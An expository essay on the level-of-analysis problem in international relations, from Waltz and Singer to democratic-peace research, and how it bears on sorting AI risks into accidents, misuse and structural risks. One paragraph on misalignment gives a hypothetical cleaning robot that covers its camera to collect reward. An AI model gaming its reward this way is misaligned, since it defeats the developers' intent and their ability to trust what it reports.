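# The levels-of-analysis problem in international relations and the classification of AI risks

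## Levels of explanation and kinds of AI risk

In international relations, a level of analysis is the scale at which a scholar describes or explains something: the individual, the organisation, the state, or the whole international system. The level-of-analysis problem is the question of whether and how explanations at different scales fit together. Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) seem to face a similar problem. They usually sort these dangers into accidents, misuse and structural risks, which also seem to belong to different scales, because an accident would be traced to a machine, misuse to a person, and a structural risk to a whole field of competitors.

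The outbreak of the First World War illustrates the problem in its original setting, international relations. One historian might attribute the war to a leader, Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany, who was impulsive and promised Austria-Hungary his support against Serbia. Another might blame the German Empire's regime, in which the army answered to the Kaiser and not to parliament, so the generals' war plans met little civilian resistance. A third might argue that any set of great powers would have been in danger, because no authority stood above them to keep the peace and each had to arm against the others. All of these accounts may be true, but it is not obvious how they fit together. They might be parts of one cause, which belong in a single list. They might be competing explanations. Or the third might describe the first two again in more general terms, in which case a list of all three counts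 something twice.

Textbooks tend to allow explanations that combine levels of analysis. LibreTexts' *Levels of Analysis and the Changing Ambitions of a Discipline* gives the example of Germany's decision in 2015 to open its borders to hundreds of thousands of refugees. A student could look at both the system level (refugee flows, economic indicators, the attitude of Germany's partners) and the individual level (Chancellor Angela Merkel's ideological background and her perception of the problem). According to the textbook, each level contributes to an overall explanation as long as the student moves between them openly and gathers separate evidence for each. The political scientist J. David Singer (1961) was stricter, arguing in *The Level-of-Analysis Problem in International Relations* that researchers cannot combine statements at two levels until they have translated one into the terms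 of the other.

### States, anarchy and Waltz's three images

The sociologist Max Weber defined a state as the body that holds the monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force. The international system is the whole set of states and their dealings with one another. In international relations, anarchy means only that this system has no central government to regulate how states treat each other. It is compatible with trade, treaties and long stretches of peace.

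Kenneth Waltz, in *Man, the State, and War* (1959), sorted explanations of war into three "images". The first finds the cause in human nature, the second in the make-up of states, and the third in the anarchic system that states form. Coker (2018), in *Still 'the human thing'?*, notes that most students now learn the term "level of analysis" instead of Waltz's "image", which Waltz later explained as a way of picturing the world. In Coker's summary, all three help make war possible, because people are disposed to fear one another, states have political interests, and the system is anarchic. Singer reports that Waltz used the term "second-image fallacy" for explaining a country's peaceful or warlike foreign policy exclusively by its domestic economy, politics or society. The title of Singer's 1960 review of the book replaced "images" with "levels of analysis", and a year later he credited the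 book as a pioneering attempt that kept to a single question, the causes of war.

Waltz's images classify explanations, which is easily confused with explaining something. Classifying a case means putting it in a group because of some feature it has, while explaining it means saying what brought it about, and so what would have had to be different for it not to happen. A librarian could shelve every book on 1914 under one of the three images without knowing why the war began. Singer held that the primary purpose of theory is to explain, and he quoted the political scientist Herbert McClosky's complaint about an elaborate scheme for studying foreign-policy decisions. McClosky wrote that until the scheme specified how its variables were related, it would remain, "like any taxonomy, fairly limited in its utility".

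### Accidents, misuse and structural risks

An AI risk taxonomy sorts possible harms from AI, or their causes, into named categories. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) found in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that most people divided the risks into accidents and misuse, and they argued for looking at structure as well. An accident risk is the risk that an AI system causes harm by behaving in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone. A misuse risk is the risk that people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, as when a fraudster fakes a relative's voice to get money. A structural risk arises from the incentives and interactions of many actors, so changing one actor would not remove it. For instance, if AI made it easier to find an enemy's hidden missile submarines, even a defensively minded government might feel pressed to strike first in a crisis,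 although no AI system had malfunctioned or been misused.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of Europe's railways in 1914. On one prominent reading, the railways helped bring on the First World War because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, though historians still dispute how much this mattered. The example illustrates how a technology could contribute to harm even when it works as designed and nobody misuses it.

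One event can fall under more than one heading. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that investigators then established that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. The crash can therefore be explained by the engineers' decision, the company or the market. The parallel with the Kaiser, the regime and the anarchic system is an inference that Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not draw, but it raises the same doubt about classification, since classifying the crash as an "accident" conveys that nobody intended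 it but very little about why it happened.

Misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of ends its developers did not intend, is harder to place. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a reward whenever its camera shows no mess might learn to cover the camera. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues, defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour and listed a wrongly specified objective among their sources, so the robot's trick would count as an accident. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates misalignment from what it calls mistakes. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) Under its definitions, a system is misaligned if it takes actions that it knows its developer did not intend, and it makes a mistake if it causes harm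 without realising it.

Other schemes divide the risks differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives misuse, misalignment and systemic risks a chapter each and lists accidents separately, with race dynamics, indifference and collective action problems. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a scheme with only two pathways, one for both accidents and malicious use and one for AI with misaligned goals, and concludes that the categories in this literature seem "fairly subjective".

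Some of this disagreement is harmless. The DeepMind paper groups risks by the kind of remedy they need, and that grouping need not match one based on who intended what. The disagreement becomes a problem when readers mistake a category's name for a statement of the cause, which is easy to do with names like "accident" and "structural".

### Where the two literatures meet

The political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe brought the word "structural" to AI risk in 2019. Zwetsloot was a doctoral student at Yale, and Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. Dafoe had earlier studied the liberal peace (the idea that liberal states seldom fight one another) and how reputation and honour contribute to wars. The two explained the word using social scientists' familiar distinction between "structure", the environment and incentives within which people act, and "agency",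 what a particular actor does. They thought that people discussing accidents and misuse tend to look no further back than the agent who took the last step before the harm.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe Waltz's third image without naming it when they observe that countries wanting to limit risky military AI lack the overarching legitimate authority that a government provides at home. They do not cite Waltz or Singer or mention levels of analysis. The contrast they do use is also not quite a contrast of levels, because structure can exist at any scale. The pressures on Uber's engineers were structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, and some of them arose inside a single company, far below the international system.

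The structural perspective on AI risk soon became a category of risk as well. Dafoe's 2020 essay on AI governance, published on the website of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has a section headed "Misuse Risks, Accident Risks, Structural Risks". In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), Sam Clarke, a researcher in the same field, argued for returning to the original usage. He found it less confusing to treat structure as a way of looking at any risk, because an accident may itself have a structural cause, such as a developer's incentive to skimp on safety.

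No author appears to have explicitly applied Singer's problem to the categories of AI risk. Kilian (2024) comes closest in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, which takes the term "structural" from Zwetsloot and Dafoe. Kilian names trust, power and incentives as the three drivers of structural risk and follows each across individual, institutional, state and global levels. Each label pairs a level with a driver. For example, distrust between states ("state/trust") may lead one of them to build untested AI into its strategic defences ("state/incentives" and "state/power"), and the outcome may be a global conflict ("global/power"). Kilian acknowledges a similar layered design in research by RAND, an American policy institute, on the declining role of facts in public life, but the reference list includes neither Singer nor Waltz. The scheme shows that one level affects another and in which direction,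 but it gives no rule for how much global danger a given level of distrust between states produces. Kilian does propose computer simulations of interacting agents, which might supply such a rule.

Hou and Green (2023), in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, use almost the same levels for another purpose. They ask whose values an AI system should serve, and they distinguish individual, organisational, national and global levels. For example, a social media company may rank posts by "engagement", meaning likes, comments and shares. The ranking serves the company, which sells more advertising, but it serves users badly because it confines them to opinions like their own. Each level identifies whose values are at stake, without specifying what caused the harm. Still, Hou and Green share a worry with Singer, since they deny that success at one level carries over to the next.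 They warn that AI that merely helped governments to align their populations with themselves would strengthen oppressive autocracies and make things worse globally.

Work in international relations makes fewer connections between levels of analysis and kinds of AI risk than one might expect. Coker applies Waltz's first image to AI and the future of war, and argues that Waltz's 1959 picture of human nature is out of date, but the kinds of AI risk are not his subject. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) borrows a different distinction from the discipline, between the "high" politics of security and survival and the "low" politics of trade and technical cooperation. Bode, in *تكنولوجيات الذكاء الاصطناعي وحقل العلاقات الدولية* ("AI technologies and the field of international relations"), reviewed what scholars of international relations have written about AI and found four main themes, none of which was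 levels of analysis: the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics. Related vocabulary does appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026), which advises that the relevant "unit of analysis", the thing whose behaviour an analyst wants to explain, is often the people and machines working together and not the AI model alone.

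Analysts who quantify AI risk already have to decide which estimates they can add together. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) traces how conflicts that do not involve great powers could make AI-related catastrophes more likely. For two of the outcomes, escalation to great-power war and catastrophic terrorism, it breaks the path into factors that are multiplied together. It also looks for factors that several paths share. Every path, for example, depends on smaller states or non-state groups obtaining sufficiently capable AI.

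Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 0.5 chance that they do so, and that if they do, each of two paths has an independent 0.4 chance of ending in disaster. Each path then carries a risk of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the two risks sum to 0.4. But the chance of at least one disaster is only 0.5 × (1 − 0.6²) = 0.32, because the sum counts cases in which both paths end in disaster twice. An analyst can easily correct for this overlap because both figures are probabilities of events in a single model. Nobody has a comparable formula for combining "the Kaiser was impulsive" with "the system was anarchic", and Singer thought that statements as different as these could not simply be added.

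## Singer's argument that statements at different levels do not add up

Only the last two of the sixteen pages in Singer's article deal with combining statements from different levels. In most of the others, he compares two levels for studying world politics, the international system and the national state. He chose them because scholars used them widely, and he noted that other levels might well prove more fruitful.

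### Vertical drift

An observer can study the cars or the traffic jam, the delinquents or the gang. Other social scientists had debated the choice between parts and whole at length, as in the dispute between microeconomics and macroeconomics, though Singer granted that it looks like a matter of convenience. Students of international relations had scarcely raised it. Their textbooks moved from the whole system to regions, social classes, elites and individuals as the needs of the moment required. Singer called this habit "vertical drift" and thought it helped explain why theory in the field was developing so slowly.

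Singer gave no worked example, but suppose a chapter on an arms race opens with the claim that anarchy forces states to arm. One state then arms much faster than its rivals, and the author attributes this to lobbying by its arms manufacturers. Later the race slows, and the author credits a cautious president. Every claim may be correct, but the author never said how much arming to expect from anarchy alone, so no course of events could have counted against the opening claim. LibreTexts similarly treats vertical drift as a kind of cherry-picking among levels.

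Singer came to the subject by reviewing Waltz in *International Conflict: Three Levels of Analysis* (1960). He took Waltz's main concern to be which level offers "the most fruitful approach" to the causes of war (quoted in Pechlivanis, *Anarchy and War*, 2012). He accepted Waltz's three levels because he thought pressure groups, classes and parties influence world politics mainly through the state. He was less convinced that the system was the most important cause of war, and suggested that the key variable might be how decision-makers perceive the system and respond to it.

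In a footnote to the review, Singer also disputed Waltz's classification of Hans Morgenthau, then the best-known theorist of power politics. Morgenthau traced politics to forces in human nature, which suggests Waltz's first image. But his theory is mostly about how states behave within a system of states, so Singer would have called him a "third-image analyst". It seems that Waltz classified Morgenthau by the ultimate cause he proposed, while Singer classified him by his subject matter. This difference was an early sign of the later charge that Waltz and Singer meant different things by a level.

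### Three demands on a model

Singer held that any model of international relations should describe, explain and predict. He conceded that every description distorts something, and compared models to maps. Mercator's projection becomes less accurate towards the poles and a polar projection towards the equator, but each is good enough for certain purposes. A scholar has to decide where distortion does the least damage.

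Singer held that an explanation has to describe causal relationships correctly and economically. If a scholar cannot have both an accurate picture and a good explanation, the scholar should choose the explanation. He ranked prediction last because, contrary to popular belief, he thought it the easiest of the three. Anyone can predict that a slowly moving car will speed up when the driver presses the accelerator, but very few people could explain why. Anyone can also predict that a country will answer a military attack in kind, but the processes behind its response are much harder to understand.

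### The international system as a level

Singer argued that scholars can study international relations as a whole only at the level of the system. At that level, they can ask how coalitions form and dissolve, how long a particular distribution of power lasts, and how the system responds when formal political institutions change, but their accounts will lack detail.

Singer saw more serious trouble with explanation. Scholars who study the system tend to exaggerate its effect on states and underrate the effect of states on the system. They could instead treat the system as a passive setting in which states act, but people naturally credit whatever they are studying with more influence than it has. System-level work therefore leans towards determinism, leaving states little real choice.

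System-level scholars also have to assume that states are much alike. Singer's example was Morgenthau's assumption that all statesmen think and act "in terms of interest defined as power". He thought that if power has a narrow meaning, such as military strength, the assumption is a caricature, like the "economic man" who cares only for gain. He also thought that if power covers whatever a state wants, the assumption fits every state and so can't distinguish between them, much as a psychologist learns little by saying that everyone pursues "self-realization". Scholars who assume that states are alike end up picturing them as billiard balls, which move differently but have nothing inside worth examining.

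Models that treat states as billiard balls, ignoring what happens inside them, are a poor basis for causal claims. A scholar might notice, for instance, that countries raise their military budgets soon after a neighbour does. They may be reacting to the neighbour, or they may all be buying the same new weapon because it has become cheap. Until someone investigates the links in between, Singer held, "one may speak only of correlation, not of consequence". He did credit the system level with manageable models, since a researcher need not study the inner workings of dozens of governments. He also expected these models to yield reasonable predictions, provided that the predictions were general.

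### The state as a level

Looking at states one by one lets a scholar see how they differ, and Singer thought valid comparisons required this. But it also brings the opposite error of exaggerating the differences. In one form of this error, scholars credit their own country with virtues and its current adversaries with vices. Singer called this "Ptolemaic parochialism", after the astronomer Ptolemy, who put the earth at the centre of the universe. He found it in the main American textbooks published since 1945, and remarked that most of them could equally pass for studies of American foreign policy.

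Studying states also raises the question of what they want. At the system level, a scholar can ignore that question or assume that every state has the same goal. At the state level, goals help to explain policy, but they also need explaining, because some process inside the country selected them. This involves an older question about free will, whether countries choose their goals or circumstances push them towards goals they barely understand. Singer took the middle position that states move towards outcomes they neither foresee nor control very well, but still prefer some outcomes and plan for them.

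Singer spent longer on whether a state responds to its neighbour's actual strength or to the strength its leaders perceive. He observed that someone who steps out of a tenth-storey window will fall whatever he believes about gravity, but that his beliefs strongly affect whether he steps out. Singer thought scholars' answers depend on their views on several other disputed questions. Some scholars think an explanation must include every link between an outside pressure and a policy, while others accept a sound deduction from theory. They also disagree about whether anyone can observe leaders' perceptions accurately enough to use them, and about what a state is. If a state is a group of people working within institutions, studying their perceptions makes sense, but if it is a single entity, it has perceptions only metaphorically.

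Singer considered the system and state levels roughly equal for description, because the system level gives a more complete picture and the state level a more detailed one. He clearly preferred the state level for explanation, because it lets scholars examine how governments make foreign policy and so replace correlation with causation. He saw little difference between the levels for prediction. Policymakers usually want to know how a particular country will react to a planned move, whereas scholars would probably rather predict the behaviour of a whole class of countries or of the system.

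Singer limited the state level's advantage in explanation to "the empiricist's point of view". He had just set out, without refuting it, the view that a deduction from a coherent theory can explain as reliably as a mass of misleading data. A scholar who holds that view need not agree that explanations improve as one moves closer to the decision. Although Singer also said that explanation matters more than description, he did not recommend the state level outright, because scholars have different interests at different times and will change levels to suit their research.

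### Two pairs of propositions

Singer then imagined a sceptical reader. If both levels concern the same world, is the difference between them more than verbal? He replied with two pairs of propositions, each with one statement about the system and one about states. In paraphrase:

| | About the system | About states |
|---|---|---|
| Great-power conflict | If two of the most powerful states are in political conflict, the system tends to split into two camps (it "bipolarizes"). | A powerful state in political conflict with a rough equal tends to press its weaker neighbours into its coalition. |
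| Diffuse power | The system is more stable if power is widely spread than if states have clustered into well-defined coalitions. | If a country's decision-makers cannot easily sort other countries into friends and foes, they tend to treat them all more uniformly and moderately. |

Singer wrote that each of the two statements about great-power conflict is useful by itself, assuming it is true, but that "each is verified by a different intellectual operation". To test the system-level statement, a researcher would compare periods when the strongest states were at odds with periods when they were not, and measure how far the other states had divided into camps. To test the statement about states, a researcher would collect disputes between well-matched powers and look in the diplomatic record for demands on their neighbours. The Cold War provides one case for the first study and perhaps dozens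 for the second.

Singer called it "the crucial thing for theoretical development" that researchers could not add statements of these two kinds together to achieve "a cumulative growth of empirical generalizations". He illustrated this with the pair on diffuse power, but instead of asking whether its two statements could be merged, he crossed the pairs. He asked what anyone would gain by merging the system-level statement about great-power conflict with the state-level statement about friends and foes, or the other way round. Such statements would "defy theoretical integration", he wrote. One might well follow from the other as a corollary, but they could not be combined immediately, and "a prior translation from one level to another must take place".

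### The argument in steps

Singer did not set his argument out formally. One reconstruction is:

1. A statement about the international system and a statement about states can concern the same events.
2. Researchers verify the two statements by different operations.
3. The two statements use different terms, so nothing new follows from them jointly until someone connects the terms.
4. Generalisations accumulate into a theory only if they share a frame of reference.
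5. Therefore, researchers cannot add the two statements together until they have translated one into the terms of the other.

Premise 1 is only roughly true of Singer's own examples. A great power's pressure on its neighbours may help cause the system to split, but it is not the same event. The gap is wider in the example of diffuse power, because the spread of power concerns armies and industry, while trouble in telling friend from foe concerns what decision-makers think. The first can occur without the second. In 1914 power in Europe was spread among several great powers, and most of them knew quite well who their allies were. A translation between Singer's levels therefore has to include claims about cause and effect, not just equivalent terms, and those claims need their own evidence.

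Premise 2, about verification, is plausible, and statistics supports it better than Singer's own argument does. *The Level of Analysis Problem Revisited* (Moul 1973) examines studies in which researchers measured the system by adding up measures of its members. War deaths in the system, for example, are the sum of each state's war deaths. Moving between levels is simple arithmetic for a measure like that, but not for a relationship between two such measures. Moul refers to the sociologist W. S. Robinson's 1950 article on "ecological correlations", which are correlations between the properties of whole groups and can differ from the correlations among the groups' members.

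An example with invented numbers shows how far apart the two can be. Imagine ten states in two periods:

| | Allied states that fight | Unallied states that fight | All states that fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early period | 0 of 2 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 10 |
| Late period | 4 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 6 of 10 |

War is more common in the period when alliances are more common, but within either period, allied states are less likely to fight than unallied ones. Both findings are correct; alliances may make the world as a whole more dangerous while protecting their members, or states may form alliances when they already expect a war. A textbook that simply listed "alliances go with war" and "alliances go with peace" among its findings would lead readers to overestimate what they knew.

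Still, two statements can be combined even if they are verified by different methods. A physicist measures the temperature of a gas with a thermometer and needs different equipment to measure the speed of its molecules. But the kinetic theory of gases connects the two measurements. The average energy of a molecule's motion from place to place equals (3/2)*kT*, where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is a fixed constant. With that equation, a physicist can turn a finding about molecules into a finding about temperature. International relations had no comparable rule for getting from the pressure that great powers exert to the number of camps in the system. Statements at the two levels could not be added because that rule was missing, and the difference in verification was mostly a symptom of its absence.

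Premise 3 is central to the argument, and one can test it by trying to combine Singer's propositions. The two statements about the system combine easily. Conflict between the strongest states tends to split the system into two camps, and a system with well-defined coalitions is less stable than one in which power is widely spread. So conflict between the strongest states should tend to leave the system less stable than it would be with power widely spread. Singer did not draw this conclusion, but it follows from what he wrote with almost no added assumptions, because two opposed camps are a case of well-defined coalitions.

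Singer does ask about combining two statements: that great-power conflict splits the system into two camps, and that decision-makers behave more moderately when they cannot easily tell friends from foes. Together these do not show that great-power conflict makes states less moderate, because neither connects the number of camps to how easily decision-makers can tell friends from foes. Such a link is plausible, since joining a camp shows a country who its friends are supposed to be, but it can fail. A government outside both camps may find the others no easier to classify than before, and one inside a camp may distrust its own allies. An inference in the opposite direction also lacks a link. A great power's pressure on its neighbours would make the system less stable only if the pressure worked and well-defined coalitions resulted.

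This supports Singer only up to a point, because statements at the same level can also lack a link. His two statements about states are that great powers press their neighbours to join coalitions, and that decision-makers are less moderate when they can easily sort other countries. Connecting them requires assuming that a country is easier to sort once it has joined a coalition. That assumption is at least about the same things as the statements it connects, namely states and how their leaders see them. Crossing levels therefore widens a gap that can exist within a single level. Singer also combined statements from different pairs, so the topic changed along with the level, which makes it harder to tell how much of the difficulty comes from the levels themselves.

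Whether Premise 4 holds depends on what it means for generalisations to "accumulate". Joining two true statements with "and" produces another true statement, so someone who knows both that great-power conflict splits the system and that great powers press their neighbours knows more than someone who knows only one of these. Singer did not deny this, but he objected to the idea that collecting such findings would produce a theory. He predicted that even if scholars spent ten years only gathering data, without theorising, the theory of international relations would probably not advance unless they gathered the data within a common frame of reference. Without one, they would have a "potpourri" of isolated facts and low-level generalisations.

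### Incompatible, redundant or unconnected

Singer assumed that the two statements about great-power conflict could both be true, even though he said they "defy theoretical integration". He also allowed that one could be a corollary of the other, which would be impossible if they contradicted each other.

Singer's remark about corollaries raises the opposite worry, that one of the statements is redundant. If statement *A* entails statement *B*, adding *B* to *A* gives no new information, and a scholar who listed both as separate discoveries would be counting one twice. But Singer wrote only that one statement "may well be" a corollary of the other, and in the case of great-power conflict neither follows from the other as stated. Great powers might press their neighbours and be refused, leaving the system unsplit, or weaker states might split it by turning to a protector without any pressure.

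Singer did not derive his statement about the system from his statement about states. What a derivation would need can be seen in a small model, again with invented numbers. Suppose each of two rival powers presses ten weaker neighbours to join it, and each neighbour gives in with probability *p*. The expected number of neighbours in a coalition is then 20*p*. If *p* is 0.8, about 16 of the 20 join and the system divides into two camps. If *p* is 0.2, only about 4 join and most states stay out. Singer's statement about states is equally true in both cases, because the great powers apply the same pressure, but the truth of his statement about the system depends on *p*, which he did not mention. Completing the derivation would require knowing how weaker states respond to pressure and how many of them must join before the system counts as bipolar.

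The real derivation would be harder, because *p* is unlikely to stay fixed. A weak state may give in because its neighbours already have, or hold out because enough others are holding out with it. In that case a scholar could not find *p* by studying one weak state at a time, and would have to trace how the states' choices affect one another, perhaps in a simulation.

A successful derivation would make the system-level statement redundant in one sense, since it would follow from the behaviour of great powers and the responses of weaker states, but it would also make the evidence more useful. If great powers fell into conflict and the system did not split, the failure would count against one of the assumptions about states, and researchers could check whether the pressure was missing or the neighbours had resisted it. Without the derivation, a student of foreign policy could conclude nothing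 definite from the same failure. Singer seems to mean that until someone has done the translation, nobody can tell whether the second statement adds to the first, repeats part of it or conflicts with it.

### What Singer allowed

Later writers have often paid more attention to Singer's prohibition on adding statements from different levels than to his remedy, translation. Ray (2001), in *Integrating Levels of Analysis in World Politics*, quotes Singer's conclusion that such statements cannot be added and "would defy theoretical integration". The quotation stops just before the clause about corollaries and the sentence about translation. Ray did not think integration hopeless, and most of his article is about how to achieve it. But a reader who knew Singer only from that quotation would think he had said that the levels can never be joined.

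In footnote 22, Singer wrote that one could conceivably develop a model that "successfully embraces both of these levels of analysis" and remains clear and consistent. He thought nobody had yet done so, though the political scientist Morton Kaplan had come fairly close in *System and Process in International Politics* (1957), a book about different types of international system, such as the balance of power and bipolarity. Some of Singer's contemporaries were more pessimistic. Moul names James Rosenau and Wolfram Hanrieder as two who believed there were logical problems with combining the levels, although Rosenau appears to have changed his mind, and Hanrieder later proposed concepts meant to cover both foreign policy and the international system.

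Singer asked each researcher to choose a level temporarily, before starting a given study. "We may utilize one level here and another there", he wrote, "but we cannot afford to shift our orientation in the midst of a study." He denied that the discipline as a whole had to decide which level was most valuable, although Onuf's summary of the problem in *Levels* (1995), "which level should we choose?", fairly describes most of Singer's article. In a preface added later to *Man, the State, and War*, Waltz complained that talk of "levels" makes the choice seem a matter of what "suits one's fancy". Singer had already insisted on the first page of his article that the choice could not be a matter of whim.

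Singer's later work followed the rule. He and the historian Melvin Small published two separate studies of the years from 1815 to 1945. One covered alliances and the onset of war in the system as a whole, and the other covered individual states' alliance commitments and their involvement in war. Moul reexamined both studies and found that the relationship between alliances and war was not the same for all states.

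Singer's rule against changing levels within a study is stricter than the advice students now receive. LibreTexts cites his complaint about vertical drift but says that one explanation may draw on several levels if the author moves between them openly, as in its example of Germany and the refugees. This openness would address part of Singer's complaint, since readers could see where the explanation changed levels, but it would not provide a way to translate statements at one level into statements at another. An author could announce every move in the arms-race chapter, from anarchy to manufacturers to the president, and still be unable to work out how much of the arming each one accounted for.

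A flat ban on changing levels is hard to reconcile with footnote 22, because any model that covers both levels has to move between them within one study. The ban and the footnote are consistent if Singer meant to forbid only moves that lack a rule, but he did not say so. He also never specified what would count as a translation or gave an example of one. He thought the discipline needed a common frame of reference, but admitted that he could not say with much certainty what it should be.

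## Two meanings of "level": what is explained and where the cause lies

Singer's demand for a translation makes sense for one meaning of "level" but much less for the other. Scholars use the word for the thing they want to explain (the unit of analysis), such as one country's foreign policy or the amount of war in the world. They also use it for the place where they look for a cause (the source of explanation), such as a leader's character or the lack of a world government.

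The two can vary independently, as some possible explanations of the arms races before 1914 illustrate:

| What a historian wants to explain | A cause in a person | A cause inside states | A cause in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's decision to build a battle fleet | The Kaiser loved ships and envied the British navy. | Steel firms and a popular Navy League wanted more ships. | No higher authority protected German trade from Britain's navy. |
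| The growth of all the great powers' armaments | Leaders in several capitals thought war was coming. | Generals and admirals had great influence over budgets in several countries. | Each power's new weapons made the others less secure, so they armed too. |

A historian who accepts all three explanations in the top row is giving several causes of one decision. But a historian who starts with the Kaiser's love of ships and ends with the growth of armaments across Europe is no longer explaining that decision, and still has to explain how Germany's fleet affected other countries' spending.

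### Waltz's causes and Singer's entities

Ray traces the double meaning back to Waltz and Singer. Waltz was explaining one outcome, war, and his images were categories of causes, all three of which he readily combined in a single explanation. Singer was mainly concerned with which entity a study describes, explains or makes predictions about. Ray quotes another scholar of war, Jack Levy, who wrote in 1998 that Singer's claim about adding statements "makes sense only if" levels refer to the dependent variable, the outcome a study tries to explain.

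Singer's examples mostly support this reading, since one statement in each of his pairs is about the system and the other is about states. But he also warns that scholars of the system exaggerate its influence on states, which is a point about causes. He doesn't seem to have fully separated the two meanings.

Later writers often treated the two meanings as one. Moul used "level of analysis" and "unit of analysis" interchangeably in 1973 and said this was common. Yurdusev complained that Singer had merged the two and that Moul had noticed the habit without trying to correct it, in *"Analiz Seviyesi" ve "Analiz Birimi"* ("Level of Analysis" and "Unit of Analysis", 2007), the Turkish version of a 1993 article.

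Yurdusev's own distinction differs from Ray's. For Yurdusev, the unit is what someone studies, which may be a single person, a group or humanity as a whole. The level is how someone studies it, not where the causes lie, and it may be philosophical, theoretical or practical. Asking what power is in general is philosophical, developing a theory of power politics is theoretical, and examining the dealings of particular great powers is practical.

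Yurdusev also matches Waltz's three images to the three units, whereas Ray treats them as causes. Ray's reading fits better because Waltz asked what people, states and the system each contribute to war. The disagreement is understandable, though, because "the state" can name either what a scholar is explaining or where the scholar finds the cause.

In a 1995 chapter, the British scholar Barry Buzan separated units of analysis from "sources of explanation". Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2018) on a later book by Buzan and Richard Little list three such sources: interaction capacity, structure and process. Interaction capacity is how far a system allows its members to exchange ideas, information, goods or violence. Structure is roughly how the members are arranged in relation to one another, for instance with or without a government above them. Process is what they regularly do to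 one another, such as trading or racing to arm. These sources are not ordered by size. The telegraph, for example, raised interaction capacity, and it could help explain the conduct of a bank, an army or an empire.

Ray criticised a textbook by Bruce Russett and colleagues for defining levels as "points on an ordered scale of size and complexity", which could be either actors or influences on actors. One of his objections was that some units do not act. A state can start a war, but the international system has no purposes and cannot start anything. He also thought the definition hid how much the difficulty of combining levels depends on which meaning a scholar has in mind. A researcher can combine levels by putting variables from each into one model if levels are places where causes lie, but not if they are different entities.

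### Several causes of one outcome

Research on the democratic peace, the finding that democracies rarely or never go to war with one another, contains both kinds of combination. According to Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025), a Stanford University research brief, Dean Babst did the pioneering statistical study in 1964. Babst, a criminologist, checked a list of 116 major wars from 1789 to 1941 and found none between two independent countries with elected governments.

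The unit of analysis in this finding is a pair of states, which political scientists call a dyad. Ray quotes John Vasquez's complaint that Waltz's images and Singer's levels both leave out the pair, even though he thought research on pairs had been much more productive.

Scholars have looked for the cause of peace between democracies in many places. Democracy Action Lab reviews several of their proposals:

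- John Owen argued that citizens and elites trust countries that they perceive as liberal, and restrain leaders who want to fight them.
- James Fearon pointed to elections. Voters can punish a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down, so democratic leaders' threats are more believable, and other governments take them seriously.
- Erik Gartzke credited economic development, open finance and shared commercial interests.
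- Christopher Layne examined four crises in which democracies nearly fought, and concluded that national interest and relative power had kept the peace.

These proposals locate the cause in people's beliefs, in a state's institutions, in the economy and in the balance of power. But they are all about the same outcome, whether a given pair of states fights, so researchers can test them against one another or combine them.

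Ray gives the example of a 1999 study by John Oneal and Bruce Russett, who predicted how likely a pair of states was to enter a militarised dispute, meaning a confrontation that involves threats or limited use of force. Their model included how democratic the pair was and how democratic the whole international system was on average. In a much simplified form, such a model looks like this:

risk for a pair in a given year = *a* + *b* × (democracy in the pair) + *c* × (average democracy in the system)

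The term *a* is the starting risk, while *b* and *c* measure how much the risk changes with each kind of democracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting risk is 3%, that joint democracy lowers it by 2 percentage points, and that a highly democratic system lowers it by another 0.5 points. A democratic pair in a highly democratic system then has a risk of 0.5%. The two reductions come from different levels, but a researcher can add them because both are changes in the same risk.

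Ray warned that a coherent theory is much harder to produce than a model of this kind. The evidence for the two causes is also uneven. Each year of data contains thousands of pairs but only one value for average democracy in the system, so a century yields just a hundred such values. And the formula is valid only if each cause has the same effect whatever the value of the other, which may not be true. Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, reports that scholars have moved from asking which level has the greatest causal impact to building theories that cover several levels.

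### Findings about states, pairs and the system

Maoz and Abdolali (1989), in *Regime Types and International Conflict, 1816-1976*, looked for a relationship between democracy and conflict in three separate units of analysis. Their results differed:

| Unit of analysis | What "democracy" stands for | What Maoz and Abdolali found |
|---|---|---|
| A state | The state's type of government | No relationship with how often the state was involved in conflict |
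| A pair of states | Whether both are democracies | Democracies rarely clashed and never fought a war with each other |
| The system | The share of all pairs in which both states are democracies | A larger share went with more disputes, but with fewer new wars and fewer disputes that turned into wars |

Ray points out that "democracy" and "peace" are different variables in each row. France can be a democracy, for example, but a share of democratic pairs can only describe a group of states. A researcher could not pool the results by averaging them, because "no relationship" among states and "never" among pairs are answers to different questions.

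Scholars still dispute the result for states. Kenneth Benoit, in *Democracies Really Are More Pacific*, found that democracies were less involved in military conflict than other states from 1960 to 1980, and blamed earlier researchers' methods for their failure to find a difference. The result also depends heavily on what counts as involvement. Gleditsch (2008), in *Peace and Democracy*, notes that democracies often join large coalitions in which some of them suffer few losses. The Netherlands had about 100 casualties in the Korean War, but a simple count of participants gives it the same weight as a country that did most of the fighting.

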